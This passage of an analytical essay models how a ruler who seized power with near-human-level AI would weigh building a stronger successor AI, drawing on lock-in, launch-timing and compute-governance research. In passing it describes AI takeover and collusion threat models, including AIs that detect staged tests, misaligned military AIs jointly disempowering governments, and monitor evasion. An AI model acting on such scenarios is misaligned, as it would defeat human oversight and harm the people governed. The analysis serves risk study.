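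If the ruler does get rid of everyone else, the AI holds the position from which most dictators have been overthrown. *Algorithmic A-Legality* (2025) argues that autonomous AI will make authoritarian states less secure in the long run, because repression cannot frighten a machine into compliance and a machine can only simulate loyalty to a party or a nation. In Spotmedia's *AI is not all good news for dictators*, the historian Yuval Noah Harari argues that an AI that learned to manipulate an American president might still face Congress, the Supreme Court, state governors and the press, but would meet far less resistance in a dictatorship.

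Both warnings apply with more force to a successor than to the AI the faction already has. The faction can restore a near-human-level AI to an earlier state, or run a thousand copies of it through a staged conspiracy to see what they do. Stalin could do neither with a minister. The faction's engineers also have a fair chance of understanding the results. They have much less chance with a system that can tell a staged conspiracy from a real one, so the faction is probably safer from this threat with the AI it has.

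### The ruler's death

Dictatorships usually survive the death of a dictator in office. Erica Frantz and Andrea Kendall-Taylor studied all 79 dictators who died in office between 1946 and 2012. *When dictators die, stability reigns* (2016) reports that the regime remained intact through the following year in 87 per cent of cases. Good Authority reports that coups occurred in 6 per cent of the years in which a ruler died, compared with 32 per cent when autocrats left power in other ways.

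This is only limited reassurance for a faction in its second year. The scholar interviewed in Meduza's *A very grim portrait* (2023) puts the survival rate of personalist dictatorships, which depend on a single leader, at about 80 per cent, but adds that they can be unstable early on, before the leader has purged rivals. Death becomes the main way leaders lose power once they have held it for decades. The averages therefore come largely from regimes that had plenty of time to become stable.

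A regime can also survive while its purposes change. *AGI and Lock-in* cites the economist Bryan Caplan's view that succession was by far the biggest source of ideological change in the communist Soviet Union and China. It also cites Anders Sandberg's analysis, which found that the average dictator would have ruled only four years longer without ageing. Both can be true, because heirs may stay in power but abandon the programme. A ruler who only wants heirs to carry out the same programme may not need stronger AI, though wanting to live longer is a separate motive for it.

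### How AI could keep a regime's goals fixed

Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman argue that AI could keep an institution pursuing the same goals for millions of years, and possibly trillions. Their argument begins with storage. Heirs who have only a dead ruler's writings are left to argue about what he meant. But an AI system that has spent years questioning him about difficult cases can be kept as an exact digital copy, which the regime can start up and consult after he dies. Error-correcting codes protect the data from small faults, and copies in many places protect it from fires and earthquakes.

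The AI systems that do the daily work are harder to keep constant, because they have to learn and what they learn may shift their values. The regime can often reset them to a state it has tested, and use copies that have seen less of the world to supervise those that have seen more. It can also put an important decision to several fresh copies, give each the same information in a different order, and follow the majority. If each copy errs 1 per cent of the time and the errors are independent, a majority of three errs in about 3 of every 10,000 decisions and a majority of five in about 1 of every 100,000.

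That calculation assumes that the copies err independently. Copies that share a flaw from training will vote for the same wrong answer, however many are asked. The three authors recommend majority votes only against drift that is effectively random. For shared flaws, a regime would have to rely on testing and on tools that show what an AI system is computing internally.

The regime must then keep anyone else from overthrowing it. If AI does every essential job, a strike or a mutiny can't bring the state down, and in principle the regime could assign one AI system to watch each person. Forethought's paper on lock-in estimates that hardware roughly matching or exceeding a human brain rented for about $10 an hour in 2022. At that price, watching one person around the clock would cost about $88,000 a year, and watching 50 million adults would cost $4.4 trillion. If computing became a hundred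 times cheaper, the total would fall to $44 billion, which a large state could pay. In the past, the price of computing has fallen between 6-fold and 300-fold per decade. Far less surveillance would probably be enough, according to the paper.

They are most confident about stability on Earth for millions of years, since a society could achieve that by stagnating completely. They are less sure that designers could exclude every source of drift, though they think it more likely than not that an institution could practically eliminate internal drift. A faction needs much less at first, because it could secure a few decades of stability and extend that period later.

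The argument requires AI at only about the human level, which is less than its conclusion might suggest. According to its authors, superintelligence doesn't seem important to it, and AI well below human ability in some areas might be enough. The faction's near-human-level AI roughly meets this standard for office work, research and surveillance. It falls short where the regime needs physical work done and has no robots, so the faction would have to keep some people loyal by the old methods for a while.

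Finnveden and his co-authors also assume an easier kind of alignment. The regime has to align only human-level systems, and the AI's values need only be close to the ruler's. It can use slow and expensive methods, because a dominant institution can forbid competitors to use faster ones. They think this version of the problem can probably be solved with enough time and investment, but they don't claim that the methods would be ready as soon as AGI arrives. A faction with near-human-level AI faces this easier version, but a successful coup doesn't show that the faction has solved it.

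A national regime doesn't meet the remaining condition, uncontested military and economic dominance. Without that dominance, it can't impose restrictions on foreign competitors, and it loses the time that would make alignment easier.

Improving the AI can even weaken the scheme. Testing works best when the testers are at least as capable as the system they test, because they can then spot any clue the system could use to recognize the test. According to the paper, an institution could avoid testing anything smarter than its testers by never improving its AI, and a regime might also rely on a less effective kind of AI because that AI's goals are more stable, in which case superior AI in anyone else's hands would be a threat. So a dominant regime has a reason to stop improving its AI, as long as it can make everyone else stop too.

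### Foreign AI projects

AI that was good enough last year may no longer be enough to defend a regime against other countries. Cotra compares this to police needing cars to catch criminals who have cars. As AI gets better at finding software flaws or directing drones, defenders need AI to keep up, and she expects that every country's military will eventually depend on AI to defend against other countries' AI. Even if a regime had an obedient population and a smooth succession, a foreign government could still train the next AI system first.

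She mainly considers a company whose lead has grown so large that neither human institutions nor other AI can defend against its systems. The company could sell them to the government, which would then depend on the company for protection against the company's own product, or keep them and develop weapons that threaten the national military. A ruler who has just come to power with a company's help would almost certainly recognize the danger to himself. If a domestic laboratory builds the successor to his AI before the state controls the laboratory, its executives could use the new system to overthrow him.

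Cotra suggests making companies sell outsiders any model they use internally, and training models to obey the law rather than the company, with third parties checking compliance. Neither remedy would appeal to a faction, because the first would end its exclusive access and the second could turn its AI against it. The faction would more likely take over the laboratory, which would remove a domestic rival but not foreign ones.

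Foreign competition can force a regime to build a successor AI, but it doesn't make that AI any safer, so building it might not restore the regime's safety either. Cotra warns that if the AI systems running the American and Chinese militaries were both badly misaligned, they might cooperate to disempower both governments, even if their goals differed.

### Why rulers sometimes block technology

Rulers in the past have also had to choose between a useful technology and a secure hold on power. In *Economic Backwardness in Political Perspective*, Acemoglu and Robinson (2006) asked why some nineteenth-century elites accepted industrialization while others obstructed it, even though all of them could have taxed the proceeds. They proposed a "political replacement effect," in which new technology can erode the advantages that keep a ruler in power, and a ruler who loses power can't rely on anyone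 to compensate him.

The algebra is in Acemoglu and Robinson's 2002 working paper. Adopting the technology costs nothing and multiplies output, and with it the ruler's tax revenue, by α, which is greater than 1. Citizens then decide whether to replace the ruler, and the cost of doing so varies by chance. On average it is μ if he has adopted the technology and γμ if he has blocked it. A high μ means a well-entrenched ruler, and γ, which is at least 1, measures how much of his entrenchment the technology would destroy. Because a new ruler always adopts, citizens have an extra reason, worth α − 1, to throw out one who has blocked. His chance of staying in power is then ½ + μ if he adopts and ½ + γμ − (α − 1) if he blocks, within the limits of 0 and 1. He adopts if

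α × (½ + μ) ≥ ½ + γμ − (α − 1)

The next table uses illustrative values for a technology that raises output by a tenth (α = 1.1) and reduces a ruler's advantage by two thirds (γ = 3). The payoff is the chance of staying in power multiplied by output, and output is 1 without the technology. In the last row, a foreign power has a 12 per cent chance of overthrowing a ruler who has the technology and a 20 per cent chance of overthrowing one who lacks it.

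| Ruler's position | Stays in power if he adopts | If he blocks | Payoff from adopting | From blocking | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong competition (μ = 0) | 50% | 40% | 0.55 | 0.40 | Adopts |
| Some advantage, but insecure (μ = 0.1) | 60% | 70% | 0.66 | 0.70 | Blocks |
| Fully secure (μ = 0.5) | 100% | 100% | 1.10 | 1.00 | Adopts |
| Insecure, with a foreign threat (μ = 0.1) | 53% | 56% | 0.58 | 0.56 | Adopts |

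Rulers with strong competitors adopt new technology because citizens would otherwise replace them, and secure rulers adopt it because they have nothing to fear from it. A ruler in between has an advantage worth protecting, which he could lose by adopting the technology, so he blocks it unless a foreign threat makes backwardness dangerous. Acemoglu and Robinson also show that blocking is more likely when holding office brings other large rewards that the technology does not increase.

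They place the United States among the competitive cases and Britain among the secure ones, with Germany joining Britain after about 1850, when its landowners allied with industrialists. Russia was insecure. It built a single railway line during the thirty-year reign of Nicholas I, whose government feared that industry would gather revolutionary workers in the cities and that railways would let them move around. After defeat in the Crimean War, his successor began building railways on a large scale. Japan's rulers changed course after an American fleet arrived in 1853, and kept much of the new industry in the hands of a few wealthy families close to the government. These classifications are interpretations. Nobody measured μ at the time, and knowing that an elite allowed railways makes it easier to classify that elite as secure.

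### Which regimes have to build a successor

A new regime resembles the insecure ruler in the second row, because it has seized real advantages but has not yet purged its rivals, and its leaders might face prison or worse if it fell. The model predicts that such a regime will block technology that could strengthen a challenger, and a successor AI controlled by an ambitious executive could do so. The regime may also fall behind in AI without choosing to. Gomes (2026) models governments that invest in digital surveillance to stay in power, and finds that deep autocracy can coexist with rapid AI progress when the surveillance works well, but that deeper authoritarianism goes with a decline in AI technology and output when it works badly.

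Adopting a successor AI is safer for the ruler in one way than railways were for the Tsar. Factories enriched industrialists whom the Tsar did not control, but a regime that owns the data centres can keep the successor and its profits to itself, much as Japan's government kept its industrialists closely tied to the state. The human part of the replacement effect, the risk that people enriched by the new technology will displace the ruler, may therefore be fairly small.

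The other, more serious difference is that a successor AI might itself replace the ruler, which a railway could not do. In the model, technology threatens a ruler only by helping other people replace him, so a ruler whom nobody can replace adopts it freely. Being secure against people would not protect him from the AI. Let r be the chance that the AI replaces him. A fully secure ruler now compares α × (1 − r) with 1, and adopts only if r is below 1 − 1/α. If the successor makes his position a tenth more valuable, he should refuse to build it once r exceeds about 9 per cent. If it doubles the value, he should accept any risk up to 50 per cent.

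The remaining pressure on a regime to build a more capable AI comes mostly from abroad. A new national regime without a close foreign rival can use its existing AI to get through its dangerous early years, and building a successor to that AI would give the regime's members something to fight over. A regime with a close rival has to build the successor when it is least able to trust its own engineers. It is in the position of Russia after the Crimean War, except that the technology it needs might overthrow it without help from revolutionaries.

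A secure national regime can manage its population, officials and succession with the AI it already has, though for some time it will also need human police. It has to build more capable AI only as long as foreign projects keep advancing and it can neither stop them nor agree on limits with them.

A global regime would have the dominance that the lock-in argument requires, though it would still have to police secret projects and make sure that its near-human-level AI was aligned. In Acemoglu and Robinson's original model, such a regime would adopt the new technology because adoption could not threaten its power. That reason disappears once the AI itself can take over, and a global regime that builds a successor AI does so because its ruler wants something the present AI cannot provide.

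## How a ruler would weigh launching stronger AI against waiting

A ruler who is safe from rivals at home and abroad may still want a successor AI, because he will eventually die and an aligned superintelligence might cure ageing. But a misaligned one might take his country and kill him. If he can choose when to launch and can stop anyone else from launching first, his best date depends on how dangerous a launch would be today, how fast his engineers can make it safer, and how likely he is to die or lose power while they work.

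In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026), the philosopher Nick Bostrom asks a similar question about when to launch superintelligence, but he considers the interests of everyone alive today and sets future generations aside. A selfish ruler considers only his own interests, so much of the reasoning also applies to him.

### Bostrom's models

In the simplest version, people can launch superintelligence immediately or never. Without it, the average person has about 40 years left. With it, Bostrom assumes, medicine would hold everyone's death rate at that of a healthy 20-year-old in a rich country, which gives a life expectancy of about 1,400 years. If the launch goes wrong, everyone dies at once. Let x be the chance of that. Launching raises life expectancy if

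(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40

which is true for any x below about 97 per cent. Bostrom compares the launch to risky surgery on a patient whose illness will otherwise kill him.

The highest acceptable risk is again 1 − 1/α, as it was for a fully secure ruler deciding whether to build a successor. Here α, the factor by which success improves a person's prospects, is 1,400 divided by 40, or 35, which gives a limit of 97 per cent. If superintelligence added only 20 years to the average life, the limit would fall to 33 per cent. The 97 per cent figure therefore depends on AI ending ageing, and we can infer very little from it about how dangerous the AI is.

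Bostrom then supposes that people can wait while safety research lowers the risk by a fixed fraction each year, though 2.5 per cent of them die each year in the meantime. If the risk starts at 50 per cent and falls by a tenth of its current value each year, the best time to launch is after 9.4 years, when the risk is about 19 per cent. If research halves the risk every year, the best wait is 3.9 years. If research removes only a hundredth of the risk each year, people should launch at once, because waiting gains them too little. Long waits make sense only when the risk starts very high and falls at a moderate rate.

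He also tries other assumptions about what people value. If people care 3 per cent less about each successive year, the 9.4-year wait lengthens to 11.3 years. If life after the launch is also twice as good, the wait drops to 6.7 years. If extra years also gradually lose value as a life gets longer, it rises to 8.4 years.

In a further version, safety research speeds up once the dangerous system exists, because researchers can then study that system and use it to help them. In one scenario, the risk falls at a rate of 70 per cent a year for about four months, 25 per cent a year for the next year, 5 per cent a year for five years, and 2 per cent a year after that. If the risk starts at 50 per cent, the best pause lasts 1.3 years and ends when the fast progress does, leaving a risk of about 26 per cent. Bostrom therefore advises "swift to harbor, slow to berth", which means reaching the capability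 quickly and then pausing before using it fully. He adds that the analysis doesn't by itself support any particular policy.

The advice would suit a regime with no competitors, since nobody would overtake it during the pause. But it depends on the regime being able to build the successor and keep it confined while people study it. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026), an economic model of slowing AI development, treats training a stronger system as a separate danger from operating one. If people can't reliably contain the successor, the regime has already taken much of the risk by the time the pause begins.

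### A rule for when to stop waiting

To adapt the model to one man, let P be the chance that a launch today ends in catastrophe for him, and let h be his chance of dying or being deposed within a year. Assume for now that he cares only about reaching the world after a successful launch. If he launches today, his chance of getting there is 1 − P. If he waits a year, and P falls by d in that time, he has to survive the year and then the launch, so his chance is (1 − h) × (1 − P + d). Multiply this out and ignore the product of h and d, which is tiny, and waiting is better if

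d > h × (1 − P)

The left side is the safety he gains by waiting a year. The right side is the chance that a launch today would have succeeded but he dies or loses power during that year.

Suppose P is 30 per cent and falling by two percentage points a year. Waiting raises the ruler's chance of success if h is below 0.02 / 0.70, or about 2.9 per cent. A one-year wait raises that chance from 70 to about 71 per cent if h is 1 per cent, and lowers it to about 68 per cent if h is 5 per cent.

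Gan credits Bostrom and an earlier model by Binder with this comparison of safety gained and exposure suffered. In Binder's model, as Bostrom describes it, people weigh the risk of the transition to superintelligence against the dangers they face until then.

The size of P matters less than one might expect. If P is 90 per cent and falling by two points a year, waiting is better for any ruler whose h is below 20 per cent. But if P isn't falling at all, he should launch at once however high P is, because he gains nothing by waiting and will die eventually. This absurd result comes from assigning no value to his present life. If he values a year of ruling at 1 per cent of everything he hopes for after the launch, the year adds one point to the left side of the rule. In the 30 per cent example, he should then wait if h is below about 4.3 per cent.

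How much extinction risk a ruler should accept to launch stronger AI depends partly on whether he wants more wealth or a longer life. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) models economic growth and extinction risk. Its planner can accept almost no extinction risk if extra consumption loses value quickly, but far more if it loses value slowly. A dictator already has more wealth than he can use, so getting richer would be a poor reason to risk extinction. Extra centuries of life would be a better reason, because the added years Bostrom considers lose value only slowly.

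### Young, old and insecure rulers

If P falls by a tenth of its current value each year, as in Bostrom's 9.4-year case, the ruler should wait until P reaches h / (h + 0.105), where 0.105 is the continuous rate equivalent to 10 per cent a year. The next table applies this to three rulers and to humanity. The rulers' values of h are illustrative, and humanity's is Carlsmith's rough allowance for existential catastrophes unrelated to AI. Bostrom puts the yearly death rate of healthy people aged 20 to 25 in developed countries at 0.05 to 0.08 per cent, so most of a young ruler's risk would come from his enemies.

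| Who is waiting | Yearly risk while waiting (h) | Yearly fall in P that justifies waiting at 30% | Launches when P reaches | Wait if P starts at 30% | Wait if P starts at 60% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Young, secure ruler | 0.5% | 0.35 points | 5% | 18 years | 25 years |
| Old, secure ruler | 5% | 3.5 points | 32% | None | 6 years |
| Young, insecure ruler | 10% | 7 points | 49% | None | 2 years |
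| Humanity | 0.1% | 0.07 points | 1% | 33 years | 39 years |

All three rulers accept more risk than would be best for humanity, because a ruler is much more likely to die or lose power in a given year than civilisation is to collapse. The young, secure ruler comes closest to that level, but he still launches at about five times the risk that would be best for humanity.

Because of this gap, safety research can sometimes make catastrophe more likely. Suppose the old ruler faces a P of 60 per cent and plans to wait six years. He has about a one in four chance of dying first and leaving the decision to a young, secure heir, who would wait until P fell to 5 per cent. Averaged over both possibilities, the risk of catastrophe is about 25 per cent. If his engineers find a technique that immediately cuts P to 30 per cent, he launches that day. The technique raises his own chance of success from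 about 50 per cent to 70, but it also raises everyone else's risk of catastrophe from about 25 per cent to 30.

The insecure ruler's choice is less simple than the table suggests, since his danger may pass. Suppose his risk is 10 per cent in the first year after the seizure, 5 per cent in the second, and 0.5 per cent a year from then on. With P at 30 per cent, waiting one year and then launching would lower his chance of success from 70 per cent to about 66, so a ruler who looked only one year ahead would launch at once. But if he waits 18 years, the chance that he survives them and the launch succeeds is about 75 per cent. Waiting is the better choice because, after the first two years, each further year adds little risk.

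A ruler can also lose office without dying. If he expects a comfortable exile, he might still benefit from life-extending medicine that someone else's superintelligence develops. If all he wants is a long life, h should include only his chance of dying. That covers the whole chance of deposition if he expects his successors to kill him.

### Medicine from the AI he already has

Near-human-level AI can give a ruler reason to wait longer by making him safer, for example by uncovering plots or guarding him. It might also lead to medical treatments that keep him alive. If these cut the old ruler's h from 5 per cent to 2.5, he should launch when P falls to 19 per cent instead of 32. From a starting P of 30 per cent, he should therefore wait about four years instead of launching at once. If they cut h to 0.5 per cent, he should wait 18 years, like the young, secure ruler.

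Bostrom finds the same effect for people in general. In his scenario of fast early safety progress and a starting risk of 80 per cent, the best pause is 6.3 years. It grows to 18 years if the death rate falls to the level he expects after a successful launch, and shrinks to 2.6 years if the death rate doubles.

Bostrom suggests that if people became confident that a treatment would arrive within five years and slow age-related decline by 90 per cent, it might make sense to put off superintelligence for 50 years. Their risk of dying over those 50 years would be lower than the risk they now face over ten.

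He doubts that near-human-level AI would reduce the world's death rate quickly, because new treatments need long clinical trials and then take years to reach most patients. A dictator who wants treatments only for himself can skip the trials, or order ones that no ethics board would allow, and he doesn't have to make a drug affordable. His own risk of dying could therefore fall well before anyone else's.

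Freezing his body for later revival is a less promising way to buy time. Carlsmith thinks the chance of revival is well below 50 per cent, and points out that even a 50 per cent chance would at most halve a person's effective risk of death. A frozen dictator would also depend on his heirs to revive him, and they might choose not to.

If medicine can keep a ruler healthy, waiting carries less personal risk, and the launch may be postponed forever. Bostrom describes how someone might put off a frightening launch each time the date arrives. The people in charge may also keep changing, with each new group healthy enough to prefer waiting another few decades. He thinks competition would normally prevent this, but that the danger is greater when one actor dominates. Bostrom objects to such a delay because it would waste the benefits of superintelligence, but someone who fears an AI takeover more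 than that loss might consider it one of the better results of a seizure.

### Carlsmith's arithmetic for society

Carlsmith, who works at Anthropic but writes here in a personal capacity, asks how long an ideally coordinated world should delay superintelligence. About 60 million of the world's 8 billion people die each year, or 0.75 per cent, and he puts the existential risk from causes other than AI at about 0.1 per cent a year. Even if safe superintelligence would eliminate both, he reasons, a year's delay is worthwhile if it lowers the risk from misaligned AI by between 0.1 and 1 percentage point. He thinks that reduction would be quite easy to achieve for at least several years, though perhaps not for decades.

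Carlsmith also considers Bostrom's annual death rate of 2.5 per cent significantly too high. A constant rate of 2.5 per cent does give an average of 40 more years of life, but real deaths cluster in old age, so fewer people die this year than that rate implies. If P starts at 50 per cent and falls by a tenth of its value each year, using Carlsmith's rate of 0.75 per cent in the rule lengthens the best wait from about 9 years to about 19. That is somewhat too long, since the people alive today will die at a higher rate as they age, but Carlsmith's figure is still the better guide to the first few years.

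The correction doesn't change the old dictator's calculation, because his death rate is well above either average, but it does mean that his interests and his subjects' differ more than Bostrom's figures suggest. At a P of 30 per cent, a person with an average death rate of 0.75 per cent gains from waiting if P falls by more than about half a point a year, while the old ruler needs a fall of 3.5 points. If safety work were lowering P by two points a year, most of his subjects would want him to wait, even if they cared only about their own survival.

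Carlsmith adds that the dangers during a delay may change. AI short of superintelligence could make pandemics easier to prevent, or help more people cause them. If the world is getting more dangerous, waiting becomes riskier, which could push even a public-spirited ruler to launch earlier.

### Objections to Bostrom's analysis

The mathematician Olle Häggström, in *Full speed ahead!*, objects that Bostrom counts only people alive today, and mostly their well-being instead of what they want. He expects that someone asked to accept even a 1 per cent chance of dying in an AI catastrophe in 2030 in exchange for a thousand-year life would think the question mad. He is also shocked that Bostrom says nothing about consent. Häggström thinks anyone taking such a step should first have the support of at least a solid majority of the world's population, and he dreads policymakers reading Bostrom's paper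 as advice.

Carlsmith calls ignoring future people in this context a "morally glaring omission", and it changes the answer a great deal. Bostrom notes that P can also stand for the expected fraction of humanity that dies, so in his model a 50 per cent chance that everyone dies is as bad as the certain death of half of humanity. Anyone who cares about later generations would consider the first much worse, because in the second case the survivors could have children and rebuild. A commenter under the forum version of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* added that, by the same reasoning, earlier generations would have risked everything for a very slim chance of immortality.

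Bostrom replied in that thread that he doesn't claim the perspective is the right one all things considered. He thinks it may form part of a more plausible view, and that philosophers can usefully work out what a position implies without endorsing it.

These are serious objections to using the model to guide humanity, but they hardly count against using it to predict a dictator. A man who has taken over a country by force has already shown that he will act without other people's consent. If he also cares little about people who don't exist yet, the features that Häggström and Carlsmith criticise make the model describe him more accurately.

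### Rulers who misjudge the risk or want something else

The prediction fails more often, I would expect, because rulers get P wrong.

Suppose h is 2 per cent, and the true P is 30 per cent and falls by a tenth of its value each year. Waiting a year would make the launch three percentage points safer, which is more than the 1.4 points needed to justify the delay, so the ruler should wait. If he believes P is only 5 per cent, he expects to gain half a point, thinks he needs 1.9, and launches. Overestimating P does less harm, because he loses a year and can then reconsider, whereas he can't undo a launch. People who seize countries are probably more confident than most, and their engineers may not dare to correct them.

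Several emperors of China's Tang dynasty died after taking elixirs meant to make them immortal. They had very good reasons to want a longer life, but they estimated P very poorly.

Even a careful ruler would struggle to estimate how fast P falls because, as Gan stresses, nobody has measured how much protection a month of safety research produces. In his main scenario, which takes its numbers from judgments by AI Futures Project, developing AI at full speed carries a 75 per cent chance of catastrophe. If a developer puts all its computing power into safety research, the underlying hazard halves every 2.9 months, so about six months of research lowers the chance of catastrophe to roughly 29 per cent. Almost any ruler should wait for that. If research is a hundred times less productive, a whole year of it lowers the chance only to about 74 per cent. The young, secure ruler should still wait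 in that case, but the insecure one should launch, and neither can know beforehand how productive the research will be.

A ruler could learn something about the risk of launching from safety tests. In one version of Bostrom's model, a system with a 20 per cent chance of causing catastrophe fails each test 20 per cent of the time, so tests expose very dangerous systems but can't reliably distinguish a 10 per cent risk from a 20 per cent one. In the scenario with fast early progress, testing lengthens the average wait from 3.9 years to about 5 and lowers the average risk at launch from 22.9 to 20.6 per cent. In some other scenarios it shortens the wait, because good results justify an earlier launch. Bostrom adds that tests are valuable only if the people in charge let the results affect their decision.

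A ruler may also want something other than his own survival. If he cares mainly about his regime, his death is only a partial loss. About 87 per cent of regimes outlast a dictator's death in office by at least a year, so if he has a 5 per cent chance of dying, the chance that his death brings down the regime is only about 0.65 per cent. With that figure as h, he should wait until P reaches about 6 per cent. An old dictator devoted to his dynasty could be nearly as patient as a young selfish one. But if he wants to be remembered as the man who created superintelligence, a launch by his heir is worthless to him, so he has a reason to hurry apart from any wish to live longer.

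### Herd's case that secure rulers become kinder

Seth Herd argues in *Extreme concentration of power over ASI has non-obvious advantages* (ASI is artificial superintelligence) that a ruler's wants may improve. He thinks the struggle for power corrupts people, but truly secure power would improve them, because most people wish others more good than ill and behave better when they are safe.

Herd argues that past rulers did most of their harm out of fear, greed or ignorance. Leopold II brutalised the Congo for rubber. A Soviet regional party chief promised Khrushchev that he would triple meat production, then slaughtered so many animals that output collapsed. Herd thinks a ruler with a loyal superintelligence would have no rivals to fear, could make everyone rich while giving up almost nothing, and could get an honest answer to any question. He expects that such a ruler would probably become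 a better person over decades or centuries of reflection. He puts the chance of a good or very good outcome at 90 to 99 per cent, and of a very bad one at 1 to 10 per cent, though he stresses how uncertain these figures are.

One commenter objected that Herd had only shown that powerful people hurt others whenever it brings them a little pleasure or profit, which is what most people mean by evil. Herd answered that profit would no longer matter to a ruler whose AI could produce anything. This doesn't address pleasure, because a ruler might still enjoy dominating people. Herd lists adulation and active power among the things a ruler might want, and concedes that no amount of safety would improve some people.

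We can't settle the matter from history, because no ruler has ever had the kind of security Herd describes. Stalin's inner circle could no longer remove him, yet in his last months he had doctors arrested on invented charges. Herd could fairly answer that Stalin still feared poison and old age.

The main difficulty in applying Herd's argument to the launch decision is that Herd assumes the loyal superintelligence already exists, while the ruler must choose the date before he has it. He has recently fought for power and may still be fighting to keep it, and according to Herd's theory, this is when people are at their worst. If he expects the successor AI to make him both immortal and good, he may rush the launch.

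A milder version of the theory favours waiting. If near-human-level AI can make a ruler secure enough for the change to begin, he may gradually come to care about his subjects and their descendants while he waits. The risk that matters to him would then be closer to humanity's 0.1 per cent a year than to his own 5 per cent, and he would have reason to keep waiting long after the point at which he would have launched out of self-interest.

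## How a freeze on AI capability could be enforced and how long it could last

A ruler who decides to wait needs everyone else to wait too, including foreign governments, the engineers who work for him and the AI that put him in power. Carlsmith calls any deliberate slowing of AI development "capability restraint" and considers it an especially political problem. A faction that has just ignored the courts and cancelled an election has fewer political constraints at home, but it still faces the technical problems.

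### Defining the limit

An order against "more capable AI" is useless to an inspector who can't measure capability. OpenAI's chief scientist suggested a measure in November 2026. Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, proposed that developers compare their models by *perplexity*, which measures how badly a model predicts text. The model reads a document one token (a word or part of a word) at a time and gives each possible next token a probability. If it gave the tokens that actually came next the probabilities p₁, p₂ and so on up to p_N, then

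perplexity = exp(−(log p₁ + log p₂ + … + log p_N) / N)

A model that always gives the right token a one-in-four chance has a perplexity of 4, as if it were guessing among four equally likely tokens. A lower perplexity means better predictions. Researchers often use the logarithm of perplexity, which they call pretraining loss. The name comes from pretraining, the first stage of training, when a model learns to predict a huge body of text.

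overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026) gives some of OpenAI's figures. GPT-3.5 had a log-perplexity of about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91, and a model at about 0.76 began to produce groundbreaking mathematics. OpenAI expects further transformative abilities at around 0.68 to 0.70. Developers could agree not to go below some value until they are better at monitoring what their models do. OpenAI's chief executive and president endorsed shared limits a week later, but according to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, they didn't say where the first limit should be, who would check compliance or what would happen to a developer that broke the rules.

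A dictatorship could settle all of that quickly, but it would still need a measure that tracks what it fears, and perplexity may not do so. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Anthropic's chief science officer, Kaplan (2026), welcomed Pachocki's proposal but found three drawbacks in using loss as a limit.

The first is that loss ignores reinforcement learning, the later stage of training in which developers reward a model for solving problems. 凤凰网科技's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026), a Chinese news report on Kaplan's article, gives his examples. OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1 have almost the same loss but score 127 and 142.5 on Anthropic's internal measure of overall capability. GPT-4.5 has a lower loss than o3 but scores 137, against 149 for o3. A limit on loss would therefore have stopped GPT-4.5 before the stronger o3. The blogger thezvi (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As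 Measure of Intelligence*, points out that the loss of OpenAI's models barely changed in the almost three years between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, so nearly all the progress came from later stages of training.

Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, estimated how much progress a cap on perplexity would allow. He compared 19 reasoning models that anyone can download, released between January 2025 and July 2026. At a fixed perplexity, their scores on a general capability index rose by 6.9 points a year, compared with 13.3 for the best such models at any perplexity. If the same ratio held for the strongest private models, a ten-year freeze on perplexity would permit about five years of ordinary progress. Ivanov isn't sure of this, especially once developers could no longer improve their models by lowering perplexity.

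Kaplan's second objection is that developers could easily make a model's loss look worse without weakening the model. Ivanov gives the extreme example of a model that never outputs the letter Z. Its perplexity is infinite because it assigns zero probability to words containing a Z, but it could be arbitrarily capable. A laboratory director who wants his projects to continue has a reason to try something subtler, and a ruler who can't follow the mathematics may not notice.

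The third objection is the most worrying for a regime that fears its own AI. If a limit covers only pretraining, developers will put more effort into reinforcement learning, which Kaplan thinks is more likely than pretraining to make a model's behaviour drift from what people intend. Anthropic has evidence that flawed reinforcement-learning tasks contributed to some recent incidents. A badly chosen limit could therefore lead engineers to use a riskier method to build the successor.

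Kaplan would also track a model's overall capability after training, its ability to evade monitoring, and how much it speeds up AI research. A regime could easily order all three tests. But engineers can run them only on a model that already exists, whereas they can watch the loss during pretraining and stop the run. So the regime would probably want several limits, each well below the level it considers dangerous, and it would have to guess that level. thezvi quotes Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of MIRI, saying that nobody predicted which capabilities would appear at which loss.

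### Chips and data centres

Computing power is easier to police than capability because it depends on expensive physical objects. Carlsmith notes that the most advanced chips depend on a few companies, such as the equipment maker ASML and the manufacturer TSMC, and that developers usually run the chips in large data centres that use a lot of electricity. He also lists controls that designers could build into chips, such as location reporting, speed limits and restrictions that let them connect only to approved machines.

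Seizing power makes a freeze much easier to enforce within the country, because no court will stop the faction from taking over every large data centre, making owners register their chips and imprisoning those who don't. But it can't seize the whole supply chain, because ASML is Dutch and TSMC makes most of its advanced chips in Taiwan. The faction and its rivals might each be able to deny chips to the other.

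The inspectors would also have to be very thorough. Regulators often set their thresholds in floating-point operations (FLOP), the basic arithmetic steps of training, and 10²⁶ FLOP is a common choice. About 32,000 chips, each sustaining 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second, could reach that threshold in three months. If a country had 5 million such chips and inspectors lost track of only 1 per cent, they would miss 50,000, which is more than enough for that training run.

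Even a threshold of 10²⁶ FLOPs may be too high. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, disclosed in December 2026 that most of the Claude models the company released that year were trained with less, including some that advanced the frontier. IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026) reports that he attributed many recent gains to better algorithms and said Anthropic now recommends a threshold of 10²⁵ for large developers. On the forum LessWrong, *backslashN's Shortform* (2026) called this very bad news for international agreements that rely on monitoring computing power. Vladimir Nesov replied that the disclosure covered only most of the models, so the strongest could have used more.

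A regime that rules with AI needs a huge number of chips. It can't dismantle its data centres, because they run its surveillance and do much of its ministries' work, but the same chips could train a more capable AI. The regime's own officials would therefore control the largest stock of dangerous hardware.

### How algorithmic progress wears a freeze down

Suppose the regime stops all its large training projects, but a secret project still has a fraction f of the computing power that the best AI needed before the freeze. If better methods halve the computing power needed for the same capability every H months, then after t months the project needs only 2^(−t/H) of the original amount. It catches up when that share has fallen to f, so

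t = H × log₂(1/f)

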